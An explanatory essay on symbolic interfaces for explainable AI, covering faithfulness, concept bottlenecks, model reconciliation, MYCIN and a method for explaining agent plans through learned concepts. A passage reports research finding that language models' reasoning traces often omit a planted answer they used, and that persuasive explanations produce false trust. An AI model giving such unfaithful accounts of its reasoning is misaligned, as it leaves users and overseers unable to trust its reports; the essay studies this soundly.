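# Human-understandable symbolic interfaces for explainable AI, and whether they help machines as well as people

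## What counts as a human-understandable symbolic interface?

A symbolic interface is a layer that lets an AI system and people exchange explanations and instructions in symbols people already understand. The symbols may be named features, if-then rules, lines of a program, logical formulas or ordinary sentences. Work on such interfaces belongs to explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems intelligible to the people who use or oversee them. It also draws on symbolic AI, an older tradition in which programmers wrote a system's knowledge by hand as facts and rules. Most current systems learn from data instead, and store what they learn as numbers that few people can read. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that people need a symbolic interface to such systems whether or not the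 systems use symbols internally.

### The basic terms

DoorKey, a small task from the MiniGrid family of simulated grid worlds, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. An agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal square on the other side of a wall. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) pairs the task with a one-line instruction, "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", and a single function that checks whether the agent is on the goal square.

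The agent's *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that it uses to choose an action in each situation. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and sometimes receives a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect, usually giving later rewards slightly less weight. The reward may carry very little information. In the key-and-door world of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, and the amount depends on how many steps it took. It gets nothing for collecting the key or unlocking the door, so if it learns to fetch the key every time, it does so without being told that keys matter.

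A *learned representation* is the set of numerical patterns that a system forms during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes such representations as compressed versions of the input that keep the information a task requires. The agent's network might turn the squares in front of the agent into a few hundred numbers. If the agent behaves differently with the key than without it, those numbers must contain information about whether it has the key, but no single number has to correspond to having it.

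A *symbol* is a discrete token, such as a word or a named feature, that stands for something and combines with other symbols by rules. A *concept* is a human-named property that someone can judge to be present or absent in an input, such as "holding the key". In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) make concepts usable by a machine by training a yes/no classifier for each one, using examples with and without the property. Their concepts for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* include holding the key, being on a ladder and being next to the skull.

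*Grounding* is the link between a symbol and the raw data or internal states it is supposed to describe. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could be meaningful in themselves and not just to the people interpreting them. His example was a person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, so every look-up leads to more characters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) restates the problem for newer systems, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends it to text in general, since words are symbols too. An interface raises a more modest problem. It must treat "holding the key" as true in the situations where the user would, whether or not "key" means anything to the agent. Even this is hard, and Kambhampati and colleagues expect any learned grounding to be noisy at best.

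The last term is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Suppose the key was always in the left-hand corner during training, and the agent learned only to visit that corner. "It went there to get the key" is then plausible but unfaithful, because the agent would go to the corner even if the key were somewhere else. Reading the explanation more carefully would not have exposed the mistake, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation leaves something out.

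### Three tests

The position of Kambhampati and colleagues yields three tests for a human-understandable symbolic interface: it must consist of discrete symbols, the symbols must already mean something to the user, and the interface must be able to carry explanations to the user, advice to the system, or both.

Heat maps and video clips fail the first test. A heat map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. In the grid world it might highlight the key, and the user would learn that the key mattered but not whether the agent was heading for it or checking that it had gone. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a dog photograph for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Similarly,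 a user who watches a video of an agent failing at a locked door may not recognise why the action was invalid in that state, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out about demonstrations of this sort. Heat maps and clips can still be useful, and Kambhampati and colleagues would keep them but add symbols.

The second test excludes codes that a machine invents for itself. For example, an agent's network might sort every situation into one of sixteen numbered codes and then pick actions by rules such as "if code 7, go forward". The codes are discrete and the rules are exact, but the user learns nothing from them. Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect the abstractions that a system forms for its own efficiency to match human ones. If someone studied code 7, found that it coincides with holding the key, and renamed it, it would then be a candidate. The test also depends on the user,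 since a customer may not understand an engineer's vocabulary.

The third test excludes labels that aren't connected to anything in the system. A glossary of everything in the grid world, with no classifier behind any entry, is discrete and meaningful but gives the user no information about the agent. Information only has to flow in one direction, though. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) treat interfacing as two-way and find that some well-known systems handle one direction better than the other. (RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning; neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning.) Users can give new lemmas to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, but it cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma of its own. It still passes the third test because it can take advice from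 users.

### The main forms

Interfaces that pass all three tests still differ considerably in how precisely their symbols are defined. Chiatti and colleagues arrange the possibilities on a spectrum. It begins with latent representations, the raw numbers inside a network, followed by weakly structured ones, such as attention patterns, which have some organisation but no defined meaning. Neither passes the tests above. Mixed representations come next, including graphs and causal models. The paper describes natural language in a similar way, because sentences have a syntax and a semantics but also convey intentions and emotions. Structured symbolic representations, such as logic programs and annotated code, are more explicit. Pure symbolic representations, at the far end, have unambiguous formal meaning, and people often have to write them by hand.

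The last column of the table uses these positions. Chiatti and colleagues do not assign positions to named concepts, decision trees or planning models, so those entries are inferred from their descriptions.

| Form | What the user reads | What the user can change | How exact its meaning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | "Holding the key: yes" | The value of a concept, or the list of concepts | Mixed: the name is an ordinary word, and a fallible classifier decides when it applies |
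| Rules and decision trees | "If holding the key and facing the door, unlock it" | A condition, a threshold or a whole rule | Structured: exact logic over named features |
| Programs | A routine that finds the key, takes it to the door and unlocks it | Any line, provided the syntax stays valid | Structured: exact when it runs, but brittle |
| Planning models | The preconditions, effects and cost of each action: unlocking requires the key | A precondition, an effect, a cost or the goal | Structured to pure: exact about what each action needs and does |
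| Formal specifications | A logical formula for "reach the goal within 50 steps" or "never enter the unsafe square" | The requirement itself | Pure: one reading only |
| Natural language | "The agent went for the key because the door would not open" | The instruction, in any wording | Mixed: flexible, and open to more than one reading |

The exactness in that column covers what follows from what, but not grounding. A formal specification that mentions "holding the key" has one logical meaning, but if the classifier for "holding the key" is wrong in one frame out of twenty, a system can satisfy the formula according to the classifier while violating it in reality. This problem hardly arises in a simulated grid, because the simulator records where the key is, but it arises immediately with a camera and a real door.

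The third column also comes with a condition. A user who edits a rule can change the agent's behavior only if the agent was using that rule.

### Beside the decision or inside it

Symbolic interfaces can be post hoc, meaning they are separate from the system and approximate it, or intrinsic, meaning the system uses the symbols to make its decisions. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes a corresponding split between researchers who believe that only models designed for explanation can be explained and those who believe that any model can be. The second group accepts that faithful explanations are hard to achieve without control over the model's design.

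Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, give a clear example of an interface that sits beside the system. They trained two neural-network agents to deliver shelves in a simulated warehouse, recorded what the agents did, and ran a program that searches for the shortest set of if-then rules to fit the recordings. The rules seem sensible. Under one, the agent goes forward when it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one square to the north. But the networks still chose every action, and the rules matched only about 8% of the agents' behaviour early in training and almost 30% at their peak, so anyone who mistook the rules for the policy would have been wrong about most of what the agents did.

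Closer agreement between such a stand-in and the original model, which researchers call *fidelity*, would help up to a point. Rudin observes that a stand-in with 90% fidelity is wrong a tenth of the time, and the user doesn't know when. Even perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In the grid world, the key leaves the floor when the agent picks it up, so "go to the door when holding the key" and "go to the door when there is no key on the floor" predict the same action in every ordinary situation, and the network may depend on either. Only an unusual experiment, such as removing the key without giving it to the agent, would distinguish them. Rudin gives an example with higher stakes, in which a rule that mentions race might reproduce the predictions of a model that predicts reoffending using only age and criminal history, because these correlate with race in the data.

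Rudin argues that explanations of this kind must be wrong, since a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. That conclusion seems hasty. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires only that an explanation identify the causally important factors and relate them correctly, which something much smaller than the model could do. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that scientists regularly learn from idealised models, provided they know where those models depart from the truth. Sreedharan and colleagues try to meet this condition by approximating the agent only near the plan in question and withholding any explanation whose estimated confidence falls below a threshold. Veronese and colleagues score their rules separately for each action, and find those for loading a shelf far more reliable than those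 for moving around. Such measurements help users judge how far to rely on an approximation, since a symbolic interface does not by itself guarantee faithfulness.

When the decision passes through the symbols, the user gets a more reliable explanation. The simplest way to do this is to use the readable object as the policy. VIPER, a method from 2018, extracts a decision tree from a trained network. If the operator runs the tree in place of the network, the tree is a faithful account of the decisions because it makes them, but if the network keeps making the decisions, the same tree is only a description. A user therefore cannot tell from the forms in the table whether the symbols make the decisions or only describe them.

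A symbolic interface often has a neural network underneath. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts named concepts and then decides from those alone. This guarantees that the decision depends on the concept values, and that overwriting a value makes the model recompute its decision, but not that a value means what its name suggests. Almudévar and colleagues show that training a component to predict a concept does not stop it from carrying other information, in the worst case the entire input. A score for "holding the key" might be 0.91 far from the door and 0.97 close to it, and the stage that makes the decision could use that difference. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) accordingly treats explanations as faithful only if the model detects each concept accurately and each concept's value represents only that concept. Jacovi and Goldberg would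 apply this sort of check to every "inherently interpretable" design. Researchers once considered attention weights inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

Reasoning traces, the text that a language model writes before its answer, are hard to classify. They appear to fit the inside arrangement, since the model writes the trace first and can use it to produce the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states that for them to fit, the information that determines the answer must pass from the prompt through the trace, with no shortcut around it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies the same requirement to robots, whose actions should result from the trace rather than be produced alongside it.

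Reasoning traces sometimes leave out shortcuts the model took. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. The traces of two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned the planted answer only about 25% and 39% of the time. Barez and colleagues concede that such tests can overstate the problem, but the omissions are too frequent to ignore. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested individual steps. They restarted a model many times from each point in its reasoning and measured how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two sentences in which the model rechecked its work looked equally important, but the first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models, asked to identify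 the important steps from the text alone, beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed.

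## Why would a system that learns its own representations need one?

An agent can learn to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal without any words at all, so it isn't obvious why anyone should add them. Kambhampati and colleagues answer that people need them. Their paper proposes a research programme and does not report a new experiment, so its case rests on the argument, which runs roughly like this:

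1. People and AI systems have to exchange explanations and advice.
2. They could do so in the system's learned representations, in raw data such as images, videos and trajectories, or in symbols that people already understand.
3. It is unreasonable to expect people to learn the system's representations.
4. Exchanging raw data costs people too much effort.
5. So the system should support an interface in symbols that people already understand, whatever it uses internally.

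The paper supports the claim about learned representations with a value judgement more than an argument. It says that making people study the machine's codes seems "a rather poor way for us to design *our* future". In its view, human-AI interaction should be organised to benefit the humans, so the machine should do the translating.

Suppose a user wants the agent to lock the door behind it. The user could say so in one sentence. But if the user can only choose between pairs of video clips, the system has to infer from many choices that the user cares about the lock and not about the shorter route or the turn at the end. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that clips can convey such a preference in principle, but think they are far too cumbersome for tasks that people can describe.

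The conclusion depends on facts about people, so it holds whether or not the system reasons in symbols, a question the paper leaves open. The paper mentions that brain implants might one day reduce the need for language, but sets this aside as too remote even for a speculative paper.

An argument by elimination has to consider every option, and this one seems to leave one out. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) propose letting people inspect, steer and edit a network's internal representations directly. A hiring manager, for example, could check whether a résumé screener relies on applicants' names, and edit out that reliance. The manager would not have to learn the network's codes, because tools can find the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, or use a second language model to describe the activity in sentences.

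But then the manager is reading named concepts and sentences, so this looks more like a way of grounding a symbolic interface in the network's internals than an alternative to having one. Huang and colleagues also find that most existing tools of this kind serve expert auditors and few serve lay users, which somewhat supports the worry about asking ordinary people to work with internal representations.

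### Two motives for symbols

Kambhampati and colleagues think that people who discuss neurosymbolic AI often conflate two reasons for wanting symbols. One is to give people and machines a shared language. The other is to help the machine itself, which can plan or learn with less computation if it can treat many situations as the same. A system could have symbols for either purpose alone.

They expect the two sets of symbols to differ because the purposes differ, and they allude to Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him. Similarly, they argue that a design pairing a fast, intuitive module with a slow, deliberate one might produce symbols, but probably ones that suit the machine.

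Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small language models to answer questions about which events overlapped in time, using several kinds of written reasoning. Long, rambling traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, while short, correct derivations written by an algorithm were among the least useful. But when a hundred people rated the texts, they found the algorithm's derivations easiest to follow and R1's traces hardest. All of the texts were in English, so the experiment shows that the text most useful to a model can differ from the text most readable to people even within one vocabulary. It doesn't show that a machine left to itself would invent a different vocabulary.

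Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest that the distinction might eventually blur. They imagine giving an agent a full "symbolic persona", a way of presenting itself in terms people understand. They note that philosophers have long argued that language, which people developed mainly to communicate, came to shape how people think. A symbolic interface built for communication could shape how machines think in the same way.

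### Three mental models

The paper's account of explanation adds a better reason for symbols than effort alone. It involves three models:

- The *agent's model*, written M^R, drives the agent's decisions.
- The *human model*, M^H, covers the user's capabilities, preferences and objectives.
- The *user's model of the agent*, M^R_h, covers what the user expects the agent to do.

Suppose the user sees the agent turn away from the door and walk to a far corner. The user thinks the agent can push the door open, but in the agent's model the door requires a key. The behaviour is puzzling only because of this difference, so a good explanation can be short, such as "unlocking requires the key". Researchers call this approach *model reconciliation*. A system that ignored the user's expectations might list its whole plan, including a dozen steps the user never doubted.

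The advice people give an agent also depends on how they think it works. They choose instructions by predicting what the agent will do with them, so someone who believes the agent already knows about keys will say "open the door" without mentioning the key.

A system can't compare the user's expectations with its own model unless the two are in comparable terms. The user's expectations are about keys and doors, so the system has to build a second description of the relevant parts of its model in those terms. It would need this description even if watching clips took no effort, because a clip of the agent fetching the key shows what happened but not which expectation was wrong.

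On this account, the system must estimate the user's expectations because it has no direct access to them, and its symbolic description of itself is also an approximation. If the estimate is wrong, the system may explain something the user already knew.

### From engine to interface

Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking why computers ever reasoned with symbols. Sun's answer, the *Compression Principle*, is that every computational model simplifies reality and explicit symbolic reasoning compensates for the information left out. Early computers had little memory and few sensors, so programmers had to simplify drastically and rely on reasoning. Sun concludes from this that models need less explicit symbolic reasoning as they keep more information about the world, and calls this the *Modeling–Reasoning Trade-off*.

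The essay's running example is a traffic light. A busy junction contains far more information than a driver can process, including the speed of every vehicle, the weather and the intentions of other drivers. The light reduces all this to red, yellow or green. Suppose that every car drives itself, exchanges data with nearby cars and predicts their paths. The cars no longer need the light, because each can work out directly whether it is safe to go. Pedestrians still need it, as do the engineer who checks the junction and the regulator who writes rules for it, because none of them can read the cars' internal representations. Sun concludes that symbols are moving from the engine of intelligent systems to the interface between those systems and people.

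The historical half of this argument is less convincing than its conclusion. Sun writes that reasoning compensates for omitted information, but also that no amount of reasoning can recover a distinction the model never represented. The second statement is surely right. If a model records only that the light is green, no deduction will reveal a cyclist running a red light. Reasoning can usefully draw out what a model implies, but that is less than the principle suggests.

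Recent language models also fit the trade-off poorly. They are very rich models, yet they do better on many problems when they write pages of intermediate text before answering. Sun could reply that this text isn't symbolic reasoning, and some of the evidence below would support that. But then the trade-off needs a clearer test for symbolic reasoning.

Sun says that symbolic artefacts need not mirror a system's internal computation, and that is true of the traffic light. But something still has to connect the symbol to the behaviour, a point Sun doesn't make. A pedestrian can rely on the "walk" signal because the cars stop for it. If the cars ignored it and merely tended to stop when it was on, the signal would look the same but be much more dangerous to rely on.

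### Systems that could take advice and explain themselves

The connection between a symbolic interface and a system's reasoning was simpler when the system reasoned with the symbols themselves. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed the Advice Taker, a program whose behaviour people could improve "merely by making statements to it", with little or no knowledge of its inner workings. The program would store each statement as a sentence in a formal language and deduce what followed from it, so it would reason with the same sentence that a person had supplied.

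McCarthy believed that people had to be able to tell a program something before it could learn it. Neural networks have since learned without this ability. The key-and-door agent, for example, learns to use keys but can't understand a sentence about them. Kambhampati and colleagues want to restore the ability to take advice without returning to McCarthy's inference engine.

MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, applied rules collected from human specialists to help doctors identify infections and choose drugs. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp. The team realised that doctors might find the rule useful in English. Later versions let a doctor type WHY to see why MYCIN had requested information, or HOW to see how it had reached a conclusion.

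*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN prompts a doctor to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN lists what it has already established about the organism and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. The doctor then types HOW about one of the established facts, and MYCIN prints "You said so". The faithfulness of these explanations was not in doubt, because MYCIN displayed the rules it used.

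An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still fail to tell people what they want to know. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug collects in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule didn't include this reason, so MYCIN couldn't explain the rule. It also couldn't give a medical reason for considering one kind of meningitis before another, because it tried its rules in the order in which people had entered them.

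### Do symbols really save effort?

Kambhampati and colleagues assert that raw data imposes an intolerable mental load, and support this mainly by suggesting that the load may have led humans to evolve language. They don't measure the load, but *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022), a later paper by members of the same group, comes close. It compares two ways for users to adjust the behaviour of simulated agents. In one, the user asks for more or less of a named attribute, such as the softness of the agent's steps, and in the other, the user repeatedly chooses the better of two clips.

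Adjusting behavior through named attributes took about 3 to 12 pieces of feedback on average, depending on the task and the version of the method. Clip comparisons took about 85 for a walking robot and about 160 for a lane-changing car or a lifting arm. In a fourth task, controlling a virtual snake, clip comparisons reached the target in only one of twenty trials.

Two things qualify these large differences. Guan and colleagues counted pieces of feedback towards randomly chosen targets, but did not ask how tired or confused anyone felt, and a request for softer steps may take more thought than a choice between clips. The system also had to learn the attributes first, from around 200 labelled clips. If labelling a clip takes about as much work as comparing two, the names would save as much work as the labelling took by the third user at the latest, but they might not for a single user with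 a single wish.

The evidence is more mixed in an experiment where both teacher and learner were people. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had 164 pairs play a game in which the learner had eight seconds to collect valuable objects and avoid those with negative value. Shape and colour together determined an object's value. The teacher, who knew the values, helped after each round, either by sending messages or by playing the round while the learner watched.

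When teachers could see the shapes and colours, learners scored about the same with messages (100 points) as with demonstrations (98). When teachers could see only the values, demonstrations worked just as well (105), but learners who received messages scored 59, the same as people with no teacher. Without shapes and colours to refer to, teachers resorted to remarks like "the top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round.

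Symbols therefore save effort when both sides perceive the same things, and a person and a neural network often don't. This makes grounding part of the argument for an interface. Words did have one advantage in the game, since only learners who received messages from fully informed teachers gave the right weight to the combination of colour and shape that was worth most. A demonstration doesn't show whether the teacher wanted the circle because it was pink, round, or both. The game was also very short, and Kambhampati and colleagues make their claim about longer and more complex tasks, where demonstrations would presumably take more time to watch and interpret.

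### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Some skills are hard to describe, however good the interface is. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and said that we know more than we can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face but could not write down how. In a 2021 column in *Communications of the ACM*, Kambhampati accepts that AI made progress on tasks like this by learning from examples, but complains that researchers now use examples even where people have explicit knowledge and are willing to share it. Kambhampati compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and tries to work them out by watching colleagues.

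That seems fair for Rubik's cube. Its rules are simple, yet one research team taught a system to solve it from billions of examples. But the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be hard to find. Medicine has textbooks and written procedures, but Clancey reports that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct. If an interface requires such people to state rules, they may give rationalisations.

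Guan and colleagues suggest a way to handle the cases in between. Few people could specify a natural human walk, but most can ask for smaller or softer steps. In their system, examples supply what people can't describe, and the names let people adjust the result. This considerably weakens the objection from tacit knowledge, because people can say something useful about a skill without describing it completely.

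### False assurance

When Kambhampati and colleagues wrote their paper, a large part of the problem seemed to be getting a neural network to produce sensible sentences about its own decisions. Language models now do this easily, which has made it harder to argue that any readable layer is better than none.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) objects that the text a model writes before its answer need not mean to the model what it means to a reader. It describes experiments in which networks learned to solve mazes from worked solutions. When the researchers gave each maze the working from a different maze but kept its correct final path, the networks still became good at solving new mazes. This shows that intermediate text can help a model without making sense. Du and colleagues' geometry problem suggests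 that some sentences do affect the answer, but readers can't tell which ones by how sensible they sound.

Users may also trust answers more than they should. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines *false trust* as the proportion of wrong answers among those that users judge correct. It was about 42% among users who saw a reasoning trace. The rate was very high for explanations that argued only for the answer, and lowest for those that gave points for and against it. How a system presents an explanation can apparently matter as much as whether it presents one.

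Rudin raised the same worry about stand-in models years earlier. Her example of a misleading rule about race has a real counterpart in COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple stand-in for COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race itself, in which case the readable stand-in misled the people who built it. She adds that anyone who keeps an opaque model and an explanation of it has two models to troubleshoot.

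Her remedy is to use a model that people can read. This looks practical for COMPAS, since a model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. Rudin denies that models generally have to be opaque to be accurate, and her evidence is strongest for data of this kind, where each column already has a meaning. She is hopeful about images too, but a robot that acts on camera input is a much harder case than a table of criminal records. Where a readable model is good enough, it gives people the shared language that Kambhampati and colleagues ask for, with no gap between the explanation and the model. The disagreement is about what to do when no readable model is good enough.

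Advocates have several replies, some better than others. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge openly that the interface is approximate. Their example is Sreedharan and colleagues' system, which withholds explanations when its confidence is low and can also detect when its vocabulary is too limited to provide an adequate explanation. This answers the charge of false assurance well, provided that the confidence estimates are accurate.

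Sun replies that explanations don't have to reproduce every internal computation, because their purpose is to help people understand, predict and trust a system. Much of that is right, but trust is a poor measure of success because a persuasive falsehood can produce it. The false-trust results suggest that persuasive explanations often do.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues offer a better reply. They say that trust in an answer should come from checking it, whether users do this themselves or rely on an independent verifier. Symbols still matter on this view, because someone has to state what a correct answer would be. Users can also check whether an agent followed their advice, so Rudin's objection hardly applies there. A user who tells the agent to lock the door behind it can try the door without having to believe any account of the agent's reasoning. That check covers only one door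 on one occasion, and the user will need other evidence about the doors that nobody tries.

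## How can an interface be built for a system that does not use symbols?

One way is to build a separate layer that experiments on the system from outside and describes the results in the user's words. Sreedharan and colleagues did this in *Bridging the Gap*. Their method requires the agent to have some model of its task, such as a simulator or a neural network that predicts the outcome of each action. People don't need to be able to read the model, as long as the layer can try actions in it and observe whether they work and what they cost.

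### Asking why the agent didn't do something else

The method answers questions of the form "why this plan and not that one?", where the user supplies the second plan, or *foil*. This suits the way people ask for explanations. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's observation that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Someone who asks why a car took a certain road wants to know why it didn't take another, and the answer may be that the other route was slower. A foil also keeps the answer short. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which deals with agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, the explanation includes only the reasons that bear on the choice between the agent's action and the foil.

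People often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unstated. The philosopher Peter Lipton acknowledged this difficulty, and *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) discusses it. "Why did you go to the corner?" might mean "rather than to the door" or "rather than waiting", and these need different answers. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by having the user spell out the whole alternative plan, which is precise but laborious. *TalkToAgent* (2025) makes this easier for an agent that controls a set of four tanks. Its language models match a typed question to a suitable explanation tool and generate the alternative scenario, but the user still has to say what the agent should have done differently.

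The layer then runs the foil in the agent's model. If the foil is as good as the agent's plan, the agent can switch to it. Otherwise, the foil either fails or costs more than the plan, and the method handles these two cases differently.

### Finding the missing condition

Suppose a user watches the key-and-door agent walk to the far corner, and asks why it didn't go straight to the door and unlock it. In the simulator, the "unlock" action fails. The user needs to know what was missing, and the layer finds out as follows:

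1. Before anyone asks a question, the developers collect a list of concepts and train a yes/no classifier for each one. They also add the negation of each concept, such as "not holding the key".
2. When an action fails, the layer lists the concepts that were absent at that moment. Each is a candidate for the missing precondition.
3. The layer takes random steps from a state in the plan or the foil, and tries the failed action in the state it reaches.
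4. If the action succeeds there, the layer strikes off every candidate that is absent from that state, because the action evidently didn't need it.
5. The layer repeats this until it has used up a fixed number of samples, and then reports a surviving candidate. If no candidate survives, it reports that its vocabulary is incomplete.

Suppose the grid also contains a ball. When the agent failed to unlock the door, "holding the key" and "ball beside the door" were both false, so either could be the missing condition. The layer soon finds a state in which the agent unlocks the door with the ball on the other side of the room, and rules out the ball's position. "Holding the key" is true in every success, so the user learns that unlocking failed because the agent did not have the key.

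Because the random walks stay close to the two plans, the layer learns only a small local part of the agent's model. It also reports only one missing condition even if there are several, since research on explanation suggests that people prefer selective answers. If a foil runs to the end without reaching the goal, the layer adds an imaginary last action that works only in goal states and looks for that action's missing precondition in the same way.

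### Calculating the confidence

A concept can survive this search by luck. If the agent is to the left of the wall in 90% of all states, it will probably be to the left of the wall in most states where any given action succeeds, whether or not that matters. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give more weight to rare concepts. Let *q* be the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and let *b* be the proportion of all sampled states in which the concept is present. With a perfect classifier, each success in which the concept is present changes the probability to

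*q* / (*q* + *b*(1 − *q*)).

This is Bayes' rule. A true precondition must be present whenever the action succeeds, while an irrelevant concept is present only with probability *b*. If *q* starts at 0.5 and the agent holds the key in 20% of states, *q* rises to 0.83 after one successful unlocking and 0.99 after three. For a concept that is present in 90% of states, three successes raise *q* only to 0.58.

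Under the strike-off rule, a single classifier error can eliminate the right answer, as happened with some of the less accurate classifiers in the paper. The final version of the method instead lowers a candidate's probability, and drops the candidate only when that probability falls below a cutoff (0.01 in the experiments).

Suppose each classifier is wrong 5% of the time, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". If unlocking requires the key, the key classifier will output "no" in 5% of successful unlockings. If the key is irrelevant, it will output "no" in 77% of them (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). The table shows five successful unlockings using these invented figures. It also assumes that the ball is beside the door in 10% of states and that the ball classifier outputs "no" each time.

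| Successful unlocking | Classifier output for "holding the key" | Probability that the key is a precondition | Probability that the ball is a precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sampling | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First | Yes | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Second | Yes | 0.94 | 0.003 (dropped) |
| Third | Yes | 0.99 | – |
| Fourth | No (misread) | 0.82 | – |
| Fifth | Yes | 0.95 | – |

The misreading costs some confidence, but one more success restores most of it.

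In the paper's tests, the search found the right concept every time, but its confidence was only about 0.5 for three of the four foils in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The missing preconditions for those three were ones like "not on the rope", which hold in almost every state, so seeing them in successful states was weak evidence. The search still chose correctly because it had eliminated every other candidate. However, the formula scores each concept separately, so eliminating the others doesn't raise the remaining concept's score. An operator who withheld every explanation with a confidence below 0.6 would have withheld three correct ones.

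Sreedharan and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong explanation, including lost trust, against its probability. That would make sense if the score were a good estimate of the probability that the explanation is right, but in these three cases the score was much too low.

### Explaining a higher cost

When the foil works but costs more than the agent's plan, the layer looks for statements such as "moving across the wet floor costs at least 5". It gets the figure by finding the lowest-cost sampled move in which the agent was on the wet floor. For each step of the foil in turn, it picks the concept with the highest minimum cost, adding up these minimums until they exceed the cost of the agent's plan. It begins with one concept per step and allows combinations only if single concepts aren't enough.

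Suppose the agent's plan has a cost of 12, and the user suggests a shorter route that starts with three dry squares and then crosses a wet patch. Each dry move costs at least 1 and each wet move at least 5. After five steps the total is at least 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 5 = 13, already above 12, so the search can stop. The user learns that the wet floor gives the shorter route a higher cost.

An "at least" statement about cost is only as reliable as the samples behind it. It is false if there is a low-cost way to cross the wet floor that no random walk found. The confidence score for costs accounts for how often the action costs at least that much regardless of the concept. The score exceeded 0.99 in tests on two variants of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target square.

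### The two user studies

In the first study, students saw a plan, a foil and two explanations in random order. They chose the more useful explanation and rated its completeness from 1 to 5. When the foil failed, one explanation named the missing concept, and the other gave only the failed action and the state in which it failed. Nineteen of 20 participants preferred the explanation that named the missing concept, and the average completeness rating was about 3.5. The few who commented mostly wanted to know more about the model, such as which actions would have worked.

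When the foil cost too much, participants chose between an explanation that linked costs to concepts and one that listed the exact cost of each action. The paper gives two figures for how many of the 20 participants preferred the concept explanation: 16 in the main text and 14 in the appendix. The figure of 14 is probably correct. Participants rated only the explanation they chose, and the average completeness rating for the concept explanations was 3.214, which is possible with 14 whole-number ratings but not with 16. If people had no preference, 14 or more would choose the concept explanation about 6% of the time, compared with less than 1% for 16 or more. The preference for concept explanations is therefore uncertain for costs, though it is clear for failures.

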